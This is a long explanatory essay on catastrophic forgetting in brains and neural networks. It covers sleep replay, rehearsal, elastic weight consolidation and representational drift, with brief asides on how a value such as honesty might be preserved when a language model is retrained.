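To show why a brain would need a slow store, McClelland and colleagues used a network designed by the psychologist David Rumelhart. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", the network should switch on every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". They trained it for 500 passes through facts about trees, flowers, birds and fish. By the 200th pass it had separated plants from animals, and by the 500th it had also separated birds from fish. They then mixed one new fact, that a sparrow is a bird, in with the old ones, and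 the network correctly gave the sparrow all the properties that robins and canaries share.

They then taught the trained network about the penguin, a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In focused training, the network saw only the penguin facts. It learned them quickly, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they could swim but not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish also swim and cannot fly, but its answers about other birds became much worse.

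In interleaved training, McClelland and colleagues mixed the penguin facts with the original ones and kept the same step size. The network learned the penguin facts more slowly, even counting only the presentations of those facts, but the training did almost no damage to what it had learned before.

The two-weight learner benefits from interleaving in the same way. Alternating between tasks A and B halves its error on A each round, so after ten turns at B the error is about 0.001. Alternating works here only because the weights (0, 1) solve both tasks. If we mix A equally with the task that maps (1, 1) to 0, the learner converges to an output of 0.5, which is wrong for both.

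The slow store also has to be slow for a statistical reason. Suppose a weight estimates how often birds fly, and each new bird moves it a fraction of the way toward 1 or 0. If the fraction is 1, the weight reflects only the last bird. If it is 0.1, the estimate is about as accurate as a plain average over 19 birds, and if it is 0.01, over 199. With a small fraction, one penguin barely changes the estimate, so another store has to hold the memory of that penguin in the meantime.

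*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* (2024) found that people who were taught two sets of rules for what comes next in a sequence did better when the sets came in blocks than when they were mixed. An ordinary recurrent network, trained on 40 sequences from one set and then 40 from the other, forgot each in turn. The network had no way to represent the two sets separately. People may do so when a block is long enough for them to notice that the rules have changed, and they would then need interleaving less.

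### Replay during sleep

Interleaving requires old experiences to recur, but the environment may not repeat them. In *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*, Wilson and McNaughton (1994) looked for a source inside the brain. They recorded from 49, 74 and 69 cells in the hippocampal area CA1 of three rats as the animals slept, searched for food and slept again, with each phase lasting about 20 minutes. Many hippocampal cells are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Pairs of cells with overlapping spots fired together while the rats ran, and they fired within a tenth of a second of each other more often in the second sleep than in the first. Pairs whose spots did not overlap showed no such increase.

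The effect was stronger during ripples, which lasted 74 milliseconds on average in these rats. It faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, so a little over a third remained after 12 minutes. Wilson and McNaughton measured which cells fired together, not in what order. Louie and Wilson (2001), in *Temporally structured replay of awake hippocampal ensemble activity*, later found that whole sequences replayed during REM sleep at about their original speed and covered up to minutes of experience.

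Most accounts of memory transfer to the neocortex concern non-REM sleep, when acetylcholine is low. Slow waves, about one a second or fewer, switch much of the cortex between silence and activity. Spindles, bursts of roughly 10 to 16 waves a second, pass between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. In the leading account, spindles tend to occur in the active phase of a slow wave, and hippocampal ripples fall within the spindles. A reactivated memory would reach the cortex when the synapses there are ready to change. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (2026) reports that current models treat the alignment of these rhythms as more important than the sleep stage.

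### Does replay strengthen memory?

Two experiments make it unlikely that replay is just a by-product of learning that does nothing for memory. Gabrielle Girardeau, Michaël Zugaro and colleagues (2009) taught rats that food was always in the same three arms of an eight-arm maze. For an hour after each day's training, the researchers used electrical pulses to cut off ripples as they began. These rats learned more slowly than others that received the same pulses about a tenth of a second after a ripple. In another experiment, cited in *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* (2024), longer ripples improved memory and shorter ones impaired it.

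Researchers can also prompt replay in sleeping people. In 2009, John Rudoy, Ken Paller and colleagues taught people where 50 pictures belonged on a screen, playing a matching sound with each, such as a meow for a cat. While the participants napped, the researchers quietly played 25 of the sounds. The participants later remembered where those 25 pictures belonged better than where the other 25 did. Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues (2020) combined 91 such experiments, with 2,004 participants in all, and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations. That would lift a person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Cues helped during non-REM sleep, but not during REM sleep or while people were awake.

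If the hippocampus replays old and new memories in the same night, they might interfere with each other. In *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recorded from the hippocampus of sleeping mice while filming their pupils, which is possible because mice sleep with their eyes open (US National Institute of Mental Health, *How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones*). During non-REM sleep, the pupils alternated between small and large. Recent experiences dominated replay when the pupils were small, and older ones were replayed more often when the pupils were large. Disrupting ripples in the small-pupil phases impaired recall of recent memories, but disrupting them in the large-pupil phases had no effect on behavior.

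This is evidence against a random mixture of old and new, but not against interleaving, because the two kinds of replay still took turns, as tasks A and B do in the alternating learner. Chang and colleagues did not show that mixing the two kinds would have caused interference, or that the mice needed to replay older memories to keep them.

### Null and contrary results

If sleep moves memories out of the hippocampus, it might also free the hippocampus to learn more the next day. *Does overnight memory consolidation support next-day learning?* (Guttesen, Harrington and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments that tested this idea, the first with 115 people. Participants learned word pairs, then either stayed awake for 12 hours or had a 12-hour break that included a night's sleep. Those who slept remembered more of the pairs, but they were not detectably better at learning new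 ones.

Reactivation may also need sleep to be useful. In *Reactivation fails to offer the improvement sleep does*, Barsky, Morgan and Stickgold (2025) had people learn to predict sun or rain from combinations of cards that indicated the weather only with some probability. Two hours later, some participants saw the cards again and counted them, a task meant to reactivate the memory. An hour after that, some participants trained on a second set of cards with different probabilities. At the final test, the scores of three of the four groups had not changed significantly. The group that had both the reminder and the new training fell by 6 points on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect is 100 (p = 0.049).

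In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, a 90-minute nap had improved performance, and new training afterward removed only that improvement. The comparison is suggestive, but it is between separate studies, and each group in the new one had only 17 or 18 people. Counting the cards may also have done little to remind people of the forecasts. Still, the drop in the last group suggests that a reminder can leave a memory more open to interference.

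Other researchers do link waking replay to learning. Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026), in *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 25 people learning a finger sequence. People with more replay during short rests improved more across those rests early in learning, and the replay clustered when their pupils were small. Yoon, Caraballo and Kim (2026), in *Neural substrates related to memory consolidation of learning multiple motor sequences*, scanned another 25 people who practiced four sequences and found no patterns specific to particular sequences in the hippocampus during rest. But they found none there during practice either, so the scans may have been unable to detect them.

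### Replay in artificial networks

Engineers can store old examples and mix them into a network's training. DeepMind's 2015 Atari networks trained this way, on random samples from their last million frames of play. Dharshan Kumaran of DeepMind told R&D World that complementary learning systems theory inspired this design. The store kept a run of similar moments from dominating the training, but it held play from only one game at a time, so it did not stop a network from forgetting one game as it learned another.

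The choice of which examples to keep matters more when a learner is trained on a sequence of tasks. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that keep the most typical members of each class, those near the border between classes, or as varied a set as possible. Stored examples take up space, and privacy rules may forbid keeping them.

In 1995, the psychologist Anthony Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal, a method that doesn't need stored examples. Before the new training, it feeds made-up inputs to the network and records its outputs. It then mixes these pairs with the new examples, so the network also trains on its own earlier behavior.

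In the two-weight learner, how well rehearsal protects task A depends on the made-up input. After task A, the weights are (0.5, 0.5), so the learner answers 1.5 to the input (1, 2). Training on that pair together with task B changes the weights to (0, 0.75). The answer on A is then 0.75, which is closer to the correct answer of 1 than the 0.5 it would give without rehearsal. The made-up input (2, 1) also gets the answer 1.5, but rehearsing it with task B changes the weights to (0, 1.5). The answer on A is then 1.5, as far from 1 as without rehearsal. Only made-up inputs with two equal numbers, like A's own, protect A completely.

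Language models can write more realistic practice material. Jiang and colleagues describe systems that generate imitations of examples from old tasks, or that prompt the model with a few examples and keep its best outputs. This avoids storing the original text, but the imitations can get worse over time or contain invented material.

Maxim Bazhenov's group has simulated something closer to sleep in spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* (2020) simulated a cortex and thalamus in which learning a new memory damaged an old one that used the same synapses. A sleep phase afterward reversed the damage, because spontaneous activity replayed both memories and changed the synapses so that they could store both.

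*Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* (2022) trained a network on two foraging tasks in turn. After training on the second task, its score on the first fell to 0.52, about chance. When training on the second task alternated with sleep phases, in which random noise drove the network and its synapses could still change, the network learned the second task without losing the first. Its weights moved toward a region that solved both tasks, as the weights of the two-weight learner do when it alternates. The networks needed no stored examples, but they were small and were tested on few tasks.

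### How much old data is enough?

Language models may need little rehearsal. Thomas Scialom and colleagues (2022) taught models eight new tasks in sequence and found that mixing in 1 percent of the earlier tasks' data almost entirely preserved the old skills. Adam Ibrahim, Benjamin Thérien and colleagues (2024) continued the basic training of language models on new text, mixing in 5 percent old data when the new text was also English and 25 percent when it was German. With suitable learning rates, the models performed about as well as models retrained on all the old and new data.

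The right share therefore depends on how different the new material is, and Jiang and colleagues describe some methods that adjust it according to how similar the tasks are. Leading companies seldom publish their mixtures, so these figures come from open research on smaller models. The figures are also based on average performance on skills and text prediction, not on rare behavior.

### New knowledge that fits

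In 2007, Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues found that the neocortex can sometimes learn quickly, although the 1995 theory had seemed to imply that it always learns slowly. They spent weeks teaching rats which flavor of food went with which place in an arena. After that, the rats learned new pairs in a single trial, and remembered them even when the researchers removed the hippocampus 48 hours later. The rats seemed to have acquired a schema, a framework of related knowledge into which new facts fit.

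McClelland returned to Rumelhart's network in 2013 to explain this. The network quickly learned new items that were consistent with what it knew, with little damage to its existing knowledge, but inconsistent items like the penguin still required interleaving. The slow store therefore learns slowly mainly when new information conflicts with what it already holds. Similarly, once the two-weight learner has reached (0, 1), a new task that maps (1, 2) to 2 needs no training.

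This could hold for both good and bad values. A trainee with a firm habit of candor might need only one example to apply it to a new product. But a salesman who has come to see customers as opponents could learn a new trick just as fast.

### Choosing what to rehearse

Replay preserves only the memories a learner replays, and brains replay some experiences more than others. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, review evidence that replay favors rewarding and otherwise salient experiences, and sometimes includes routes an animal has never taken. They also point out that many models replay well-learned items more often, which strengthens those items further and crowds out the rest. Their own model suppresses often-repeated material. They predict that the brain has a mechanism that does this too, but nobody has yet identified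 it.

In *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems* (2022), experiences compete for a limited number of replays during slow-wave sleep, and recent, frequent or otherwise salient ones are more likely to be replayed. If people's brains work like this, a sale that earned a large bonus could be replayed often, while an honest answer with no notable consequences might be replayed rarely. But according to McClelland and colleagues, what many experiences share consolidates most easily, so honesty practiced in every part of life should last better than honesty practiced only in rare emergencies.

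A company that retrains a language model has to choose deliberately which old examples to replay. Suppose it has a million old training examples, of which 100 show the model staying honest when a lie would help. A random 1 percent sample contains one of these on average and has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Keeping the most typical examples instead would probably preserve even fewer. The company could add all 100 by hand, but only if somebody has recognized that honesty is at risk and knows which examples show it.

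Rehearsal can also preserve mistakes. Generated examples add a further risk because they reflect the model's state when it generates them. If the two-weight learner generates its practice examples only after training on B, it answers 0.5 to the input (1, 1), and rehearsing that answer preserves the damage.

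## Slowing change in the connections that matter most

Rehearsal protects old learning only if the learner keeps seeing old examples or good imitations of them. A learner could do without them if each connection resisted change in proportion to how much earlier learning depends on it. Neuroscientists reached this idea by calculating how long a memory can last in synapses that keep changing, and engineers later built it into artificial networks.

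### Why simple synapses forget quickly

Models of memory from the 1980s suggested that a network's capacity grows in proportion to its size. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, explain that these models ignored the limits on how strong a real synapse can become. In 1994, Daniel Amit and Stefano Fusi showed how much those limits matter. Suppose every synapse is either weak or strong, and each new memory changes a random fraction q of them. Later memories then gradually overwrite earlier ones. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, give the resulting lifetime, leaving out constant factors:

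lifetime = ln(q × √N) / (q × r)

N is the number of synapses and r is the number of new memories per unit of time. The lifetime ends when even an observer who could read every synapse could not tell the memory from the noise left by other memories, so a real brain would lose the memory sooner.

If q is 0.1 and there are 10¹⁴ synapses, roughly the human number, a memory survives about 138 later ones. With 10¹⁰ synapses it survives about 92, so having ten thousand times as many synapses makes a memory last only about 50% longer. Lowering q to 0.001 lets a memory in the larger network survive about 9,200 later ones, but each memory then starts out 100 times weaker.

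Removing the limits on synaptic strength would be a poor remedy. The Hopfield network, a classic model of memory without such limits, loses all its memories, including the newest, once it holds more than about 0.138 patterns per unit. Zenke and Laborieux conclude that such a network needs some gradual forgetting to stay usable.

### Synapses that change at several speeds

In 2005, Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed the cascade model, in which a synapse is still either weak or strong, but each strength has a series of levels. When a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, it moves down a level. Its strength stays the same, but it becomes less likely to weaken. Synapses on the top level change easily, while those with a long record of consistent signals hardly change.

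A memory's signal then fades roughly as 1/t instead of exponentially, where t is the number of later memories. According to *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017), a memory's initial strength and lifetime both grow with the square root of the number of synapses. However, *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) points out that a mixture of simple fast and slow synapses would scale just as well.

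Benna and Fusi improved on this by letting the fast and slow parts of a synapse influence each other. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. Each later beaker is twice as large as the one before and each later tube is half as wide, so a change spreads down the row increasingly slowly. Liquid also flows back, so the later beakers pull the first one toward its long-term level.

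In one simulation, a synapse that had received five strengthening signals stayed weaker after a single weakening signal. After 50 strengthening signals, even two weakening signals had only a temporary effect.

The signal in this model fades as 1/√t, so about a hundredth of it remains after 10,000 later memories. If it faded as 1/t, only a ten-thousandth would remain. Memory lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, and Benna and Fusi calculate that this could extend the capacity of a human-sized brain by a factor of almost 10 million. The calculation assumes that memories are random and unrelated. It also assumes that strengthening and weakening balance, and performance drops drastically when they don't.

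### Evidence from dendritic spines

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, tiny bumps on the receiving cell that researchers can photograph repeatedly in a living mouse. In *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, Yang, Pan and Gan (2009) trained mice to stay on a rotating rod that gradually sped up. The mice grew new spines in the motor cortex within two days, but more than three quarters of these disappeared over the next two weeks. Of 42 new spines the researchers followed for longer, only two lasted three months.

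The few new spines that survived seem to matter. A week after training began, mice that had kept more new spines from the first two days ran better (correlation 0.93). The total number of new spines did not predict performance (−0.13). Yang and colleagues estimate that the new spines that last for life after two days of learning make up about 0.04 percent of the spines in the region, which could still be about 2 million spines. They extrapolated this from only a handful of spines that they saw last for months.

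In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues tested whether a skill depends on particular spines. The University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain* describes a genetic probe that marks new or newly enlarged spines and shrinks them under blue light. After mice practiced a motor task, the researchers shone the light on the motor cortex. The marked spines shrank, and the mice lost their improvement. When the researchers instead shrank spines that a different motor task had enlarged, this did not harm the skill. The marked spines were concentrated in 10 to 20 percent of the neurons.

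This is good evidence that the skill depended on those spines, but it does not show that the brain measures a spine's importance and protects it accordingly. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* says that researchers only partly understand what determines how long a spine lasts.

*Memory engram stability and flexibility* (Zaki and Cai, 2024) reviews one candidate mechanism, synaptic tagging and capture. According to this hypothesis, an experience leaves a temporary tag on a synapse, and the change to that synapse lasts only if it also captures certain proteins. Another event can trigger the supply of those proteins, so whether a memory lasts may depend partly on what else happens around that time.

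### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, applied the idea to artificial networks. They called their method elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and derived it from Bayes' rule. The hypothesis is now a setting of the weights, w, and the evidence is the data from tasks A and B. In logarithms:

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B)

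The first term on the right is the error on task B with its sign reversed. The last term is the same for all weights, so we can ignore it. All the information the learner needs about A is in p(w | A), the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data. If the learner had this distribution, it would no longer need A's examples.

Nobody can calculate the distribution exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it by a bell curve centered on w*, the weights at the end of task A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so apart from a constant:

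−log p(w | A) ≈ ½ Σ F_ij (w_i − w_i*)(w_j − w_j*), summed over all pairs of weights

F is the Fisher information matrix. Near w*, it gives the curvature of A's error, meaning how sharply the error rises as the weights move away. A network with a million weights has a trillion such pairs, so EWC keeps only the terms that pair a weight with itself. A factor λ sets how much the old task counts, and the learner then minimizes:

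error on B + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight.

### EWC on the two-weight learner

In a linear learner, F_ij is the average product of inputs i and j. Task A's only input is (1, 1), so all four entries of F are 1. If we measure error as half the squared difference, the full penalty is (λ/2)(w1 + w2 − 1)², which is λ times the error on A. The error on B is ½w1². Both are zero at (0, 1), so training on B with this penalty leads the learner to the weights that solve both tasks, without using A's data again.

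The usual version, which keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, does worse. At λ = 1, the learner minimizes ½w1² + ½(w1 − 0.5)² + ½(w2 − 0.5)². The first two terms balance at w1 = 0.25, and the third is smallest at w2 = 0.5. Changing λ reduces the damage to one task only by increasing it for the other.

| Method | Weights after B | Answer on A (correct: 1) | Answer on B (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
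| Ordinary training | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Diagonal EWC, λ = 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal EWC, λ = 9 | (0.45, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Full matrix | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal doesn't capture that lowering w1 does no harm if w2 rises by the same amount. This omission causes no trouble when the tasks come in the opposite order. With both weights starting at 0, the learner already solves B, for which w1 has an importance of 1 and w2 has an importance of 0. Training on A then raises w2 to 1 and leaves w1 at 0, which solves both tasks. Diagonal EWC can therefore protect a task that depends on particular weights, but it struggles to protect one that depends on a combination of them.

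### Other ways to estimate importance

EWC needs a separate calculation at the end of each task, and Zenke and Laborieux find it hard to see how a synapse could perform it. Friedemann Zenke, Ben Poole and Surya Ganguli proposed an alternative in 2017, called synaptic intelligence. Each weight keeps a running total, ω, of how much its own changes have reduced the error. At the end of the task:

importance = ω / (Δ² + ε)

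Here Δ is how far the weight moved during the task, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. During task A, the two-weight learner's error falls from 0.5 to 0. If the steps are very small, each weight accounts for a reduction of 0.25 and moves by 0.5, so its importance is 0.25/0.25 = 1, the same as in EWC.

Memory-aware synapses, which Rahaf Aljundi and colleagues introduced in 2018, rates weights by their effect on the network's output instead of its error. A weight is important if a small change in it would greatly change the squared size of the output, averaged over many inputs. This calculation doesn't require the correct answers, so engineers can run it on any inputs the network receives in use. On task A, it also rates the two weights as equally important.

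Both methods can overlook important weights that EWC detects. If the two-weight learner is trained on task B first, its answer is already right, so neither weight moves and synaptic intelligence assigns no importance to either. Memory-aware synapses also assigns none, because the output is 0 and a tiny change in a weight barely affects the output's square. Training on A then raises both weights to 0.5 and makes the answer on B wrong.

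### Early success and the need for task labels

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on scrambled-digit tasks like those Masse, Grant and Freedman later used. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the next task. EWC did well at both retaining old tasks and learning new ones. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

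The harder test used sets of ten Atari games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. A single network with EWC learned several games, though it did not match ten separate networks. The system also helped EWC by working out which game it was playing, keeping a separate store of recent play for each game, and using a few game-specific settings.

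The researchers then checked the importance estimates by adding random noise to a trained network's weights. Noise that favored the less important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the estimates, did as much harm as the noise that favored the less important weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights don't matter.

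Later tests showed how much these methods depend on being given the task. In 2019, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias compared methods on digits that a network learned in five pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. When they gave the network the pair each test digit came from, EWC and synaptic intelligence both scored about 99 percent. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, both scored about 20 percent, which is what a network would score if it recognized only the last pair. Protecting weights could not help the network tell a 1 from a 2, because it had never trained on the two together.

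The standard methods also require information about when one task ends and the next begins. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) avoids this by recalculating importance every 10,000 steps. The Benna–Fusi synapse needs no such schedule. Zenke and Laborieux describe a 2018 experiment by Christos Kaplanis and colleagues, who used these synapses in a network that alternated between balancing a pole and catching falling blocks. It relearned each task faster than an ordinary network, which could not relearn pole balancing at all. Whether this works on problems as hard as the Atari games is still unknown.

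Protection also accumulates across tasks. If ten earlier tasks each gave a weight an importance of 1, and a new task pulls on it as strongly as one of them, the weight moves only an eleventh of the way to the new task's best value. *NORACL* (2026) derives a similar result for EWC in a fixed-size network, where the share of each new task that the network can store shrinks as a power of the number of tasks.

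### Results on large language models

Jiang and colleagues report that penalties like EWC's helped Gemma 2, a language model from Google, keep earlier abilities as it continued training on new text. They add that success depends on how accurately engineers estimate the importance of each connection.

The method has done less well over long sequences. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model learn 100 sets of questions and answers one after another, without keeping the old examples or telling the model which set a question came from. They started with 90 combinations of methods and dropped the weakest after 10, 20 and 50 sets. Both EWC and synaptic intelligence, when used alone, were dropped in the first two cuts.

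They then tested synaptic intelligence, replay and two other methods in every combination. The table shows how many percentage points adding each method changed, on average, the share of answers the model still got right at the end.

| Material | Synaptic intelligence | Replay of generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | +0.3 | +9.5 |
| Invented facts | +5.8 | +18.5 |
| Real questions | +6.3 | +19.3 |

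The gain on random symbols was too small to distinguish from chance. This may be partly because the best combinations trained a new set of small added weights for each task and then merged them into the model. Synaptic intelligence applied its old importance scores to each new set, even though the new weights had a different function.

The best combination overall used all four methods and kept 34.9 percent of the answers on average, against 1.2 percent for ordinary training. Protecting important weights therefore seems worth adding to replay, but is a poor substitute for it. Even with the best combinations, the model lost a lot of its general ability in mathematics and other subjects, which the training had not rehearsed.

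### Measuring importance for a value

These experiments measured importance for tasks with clear sets of examples, but a value such as honesty has no such set. A random sample of ordinary work would be a poor guide to which weights matter for honesty, just as it is a poor guide to what to replay. If one example in 10,000 involves a temptation to lie, and a weight has an importance of 1 in that example and 0 in the rest, its average importance is 0.0001. At λ = 1, a new task that pulls on the weight with a strength of 1 would move it 99.99 percent of the way to the best setting for that task.

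Engineers could instead collect situations that test honesty and measure each connection's importance only on those. With memory-aware synapses, they would not have to agree on the right answers, but the method would protect whatever the model already does in those situations, including any dishonesty.

A firmly held value can also look unimportant. When a model chooses between two answers, EWC's measure of importance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the honest answer. This is 0.25 if the model is honest half the time but only about 0.01 if it is honest 99 percent of the time, so the same weight gets about a 25th of the protection. A small change to the weight would hardly affect such a confident answer, but the spring stays just as weak when training pushes the weight a long way. Synaptic intelligence would give no protection to a value that the model acquired before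 the running totals began.

Values probably also depend on many weights together, and the diagonal version fails in such cases. Suppose an honest answer depends on the sum of 10,000 weights, each with an importance of 1. If every weight falls by 0.0001, the answer changes by 1, which is the whole difference between right and wrong in task A. The true error rises by 0.5, but at λ = 1 the diagonal penalty is only 0.00005, because no single weight has moved far.

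Even a perfect estimate of importance would not help when a lesson contradicts the value. On the task that maps (1, 1) to 0, the full matrix at λ = 1 gives an answer of 0.5, the same compromise as mixing that task with A. A larger λ would keep the answer closer to 1, whether or not 1 was right.

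## Stable behavior on changing connections: representational drift

Methods like EWC preserve a behavior by preserving the connections behind it, but brains may not work that way. When researchers track the same brain cells for weeks, they often find that the cells responding to a particular place, smell or decision change while the animal's behavior stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

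### Recordings over weeks

In 2013, Yaniv Ziv, Mark Schnitzer and colleagues at Stanford published recordings from four mice with miniature microscopes on their heads. The mice ran along a familiar 84-centimeter track in ten sessions over 45 days, and the researchers tracked 515 to 1,040 hippocampal cells in each mouse. Of the cells that marked a place on the track in one session, about 25 percent did so again five days later, and about 15 percent after 30 days. The cells that returned usually marked the same spot as before and were enough to locate the mouse. The researchers trained a decoder, a program that estimates the mouse's position from cell activity, on one day's recordings. Its median error was under 7 centimeters that day and at most about 13 centimeters a month later.

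Stable running on a track shows little about memory, because a mouse can run without remembering much. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) recorded neurons in five mice for about a month while the mice performed a task they had already learned. In a virtual maze, the color of the walls told the mouse whether to turn left or right for a reward. After about 20 days, most cells whose activity had been clearly related to the task had lost or changed that relationship. Only about 7 percent of cells stayed consistent throughout. The mice still performed almost perfectly on the first few trials of each day, so they were not relearning the task every morning.

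In other mice, the researchers briefly silenced this part of the cortex, and performance fell from about 85 percent correct to just above chance. This suggests that the mice needed the drifting region, although the silencing may have spread to neighboring areas. The stable 7 percent of cells are unlikely to have guided the mice alone, because for most of each run the least consistent cells predicted the correct turn better than the most consistent ones. The stable cells were informative mainly near the end of the run, when silencing the region had no significant effect.

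In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2020), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues found even more drift in the area of the cortex that first receives signals about smells. They followed 379 cells in six mice for 32 days, and only 2.8 percent kept stable responses. A decoder trained on the first day's responses to the first sniff identified 74 percent of smells that day but only 33 percent on the last day. Guessing would give 25 percent. In another experiment, mice learned in a single session that one smell came with a shock. The mice kept trying to escape from that smell even as the cells' responses to it drifted as fast as their responses to neutral smells. However, Schoonover and colleagues question whether this area identifies smells, so the fear memory may have depended on cells elsewhere.

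Drift varies across the brain. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* notes that responses in the visual cortex to simple features, such as the angle of an edge, seem very stable for weeks, as do responses in the motor cortex during learned movements. Areas that link sensations to actions may need more flexibility.

### Synapses that come and go

Individual synapses can be even less consistent than cells. In *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, researchers used light to activate cells on one side of a mouse's hippocampus and measured the responses of single dendritic spines on the other side, every four days for 16 days. Of 929 spines, 175 responded at least once, and most of these responded in only one session. The number of responding spines on each stretch of dendrite stayed about the same, so the cell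 received steady input from changing synapses. Some of the spines that didn't respond may have had working synapses, since synapses of this kind often fail to release their transmitter.

Some studies estimate that hippocampal spines are highly stable, while others estimate that almost all of them are replaced within a few weeks. Many of these studies used repeated anesthesia, which itself affects spines. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* finds that short-lived spines tend to be small. Small, weak spines could turn over rapidly while a few lasting spines support a skill, as in the motor cortex.

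### How behavior can stay the same

In the two-weight learner, the weights could move along the line of solutions to task A, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), and no test on A would detect it. Diagonal EWC would penalize this harmless change more than a damaging one. At λ = 1, its penalty is 0.25 for moving to (0, 1) but only 0.125 for moving to (0, 0.5), which halves the answer on A. The full-matrix version would not penalize the move to (0, 1).

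Larger networks have more room to drift. Each task that a linear learner must keep generally removes one direction in which its weights can move freely. Tasks A and B leave the two-weight learner with no free directions, but a learner with 1,000 weights and ten tasks still has 990. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes the proposal that drift in the brain stays within such a "null coding space", where it doesn't affect what other areas read from the cells.

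Random changes would not stay there by themselves. Suppose each weight in the two-weight learner changes by about 0.01 a day in a random direction, and the learner also takes one ordinary training step on A each day, which removes a fifth of any error. The table shows how far the learner's answers typically move (one standard deviation).

| Answer | After 100 days | After 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
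| Task A, never practiced | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Task A, practiced daily | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Input (1, 0), while practicing only A | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Daily practice keeps the answer on A nearly constant, but the weights keep moving along the line. The answer to the input (1, 0) keeps changing because it depends only on w1.

Repeated experience also slowed drift in Schoonover and colleagues' mice. The researchers measured drift as the angle between patterns of activity, where 90 degrees means the patterns have nothing in common. Responses to smells that the mice met every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar smells. When the daily exposure stopped, drift for the familiar smells rose to 1.0 degrees a day, the same as for unfamiliar ones. The mice got no reward or correction during these exposures, so experience alone seems to have steadied the responses.

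Redundancy can help too, since other cells can make up for one that drops out. In *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed recordings of 617 cells from Driscoll and colleagues' experiment and 1,053 cells from the visual cortex. Cells that shared more of their information with others tended to drift less. Heiney and colleagues suggest that feedback through shared connections may correct these cells, but the correlation does not prove this.

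Even when drift changes the signal, behavior can stay the same if the cells that read the signal keep adjusting. If a cell's response falls from 1 to 0.8, a downstream synapse can compensate by strengthening from 1 to 1.25. Driscoll and colleagues found that a fixed decoder stayed above chance for weeks, but they thought the brain would probably need an adjusting one to do better. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026) showed in simulation that the error of a continually adjusting readout stays within limits if drift is slow enough. This readout learns by comparing its output with the correct answer, so it needs a source for that answer.

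### What causes drift?

One explanation for drift is noisy learning. Random changes push the synapses away from a working arrangement, and corrections move them to a nearby arrangement that works equally well, as daily practice does in the two-weight learner.

Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose that drift can occur without any change in synapses if cells' excitability, or how easily input makes them fire, changes over time. In their simulated network of 2,592 cells, many cells inhibit one another. When one becomes less excitable, its neighbors receive less inhibition and take over some of the inputs it used to respond to. The network's output to other areas stays almost the same, even though all synapses are fixed. The simulation reproduced how often cells joined and left the active group in Driscoll and colleagues' data, and how quickly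 smell responses diverged in Schoonover and colleagues' data.

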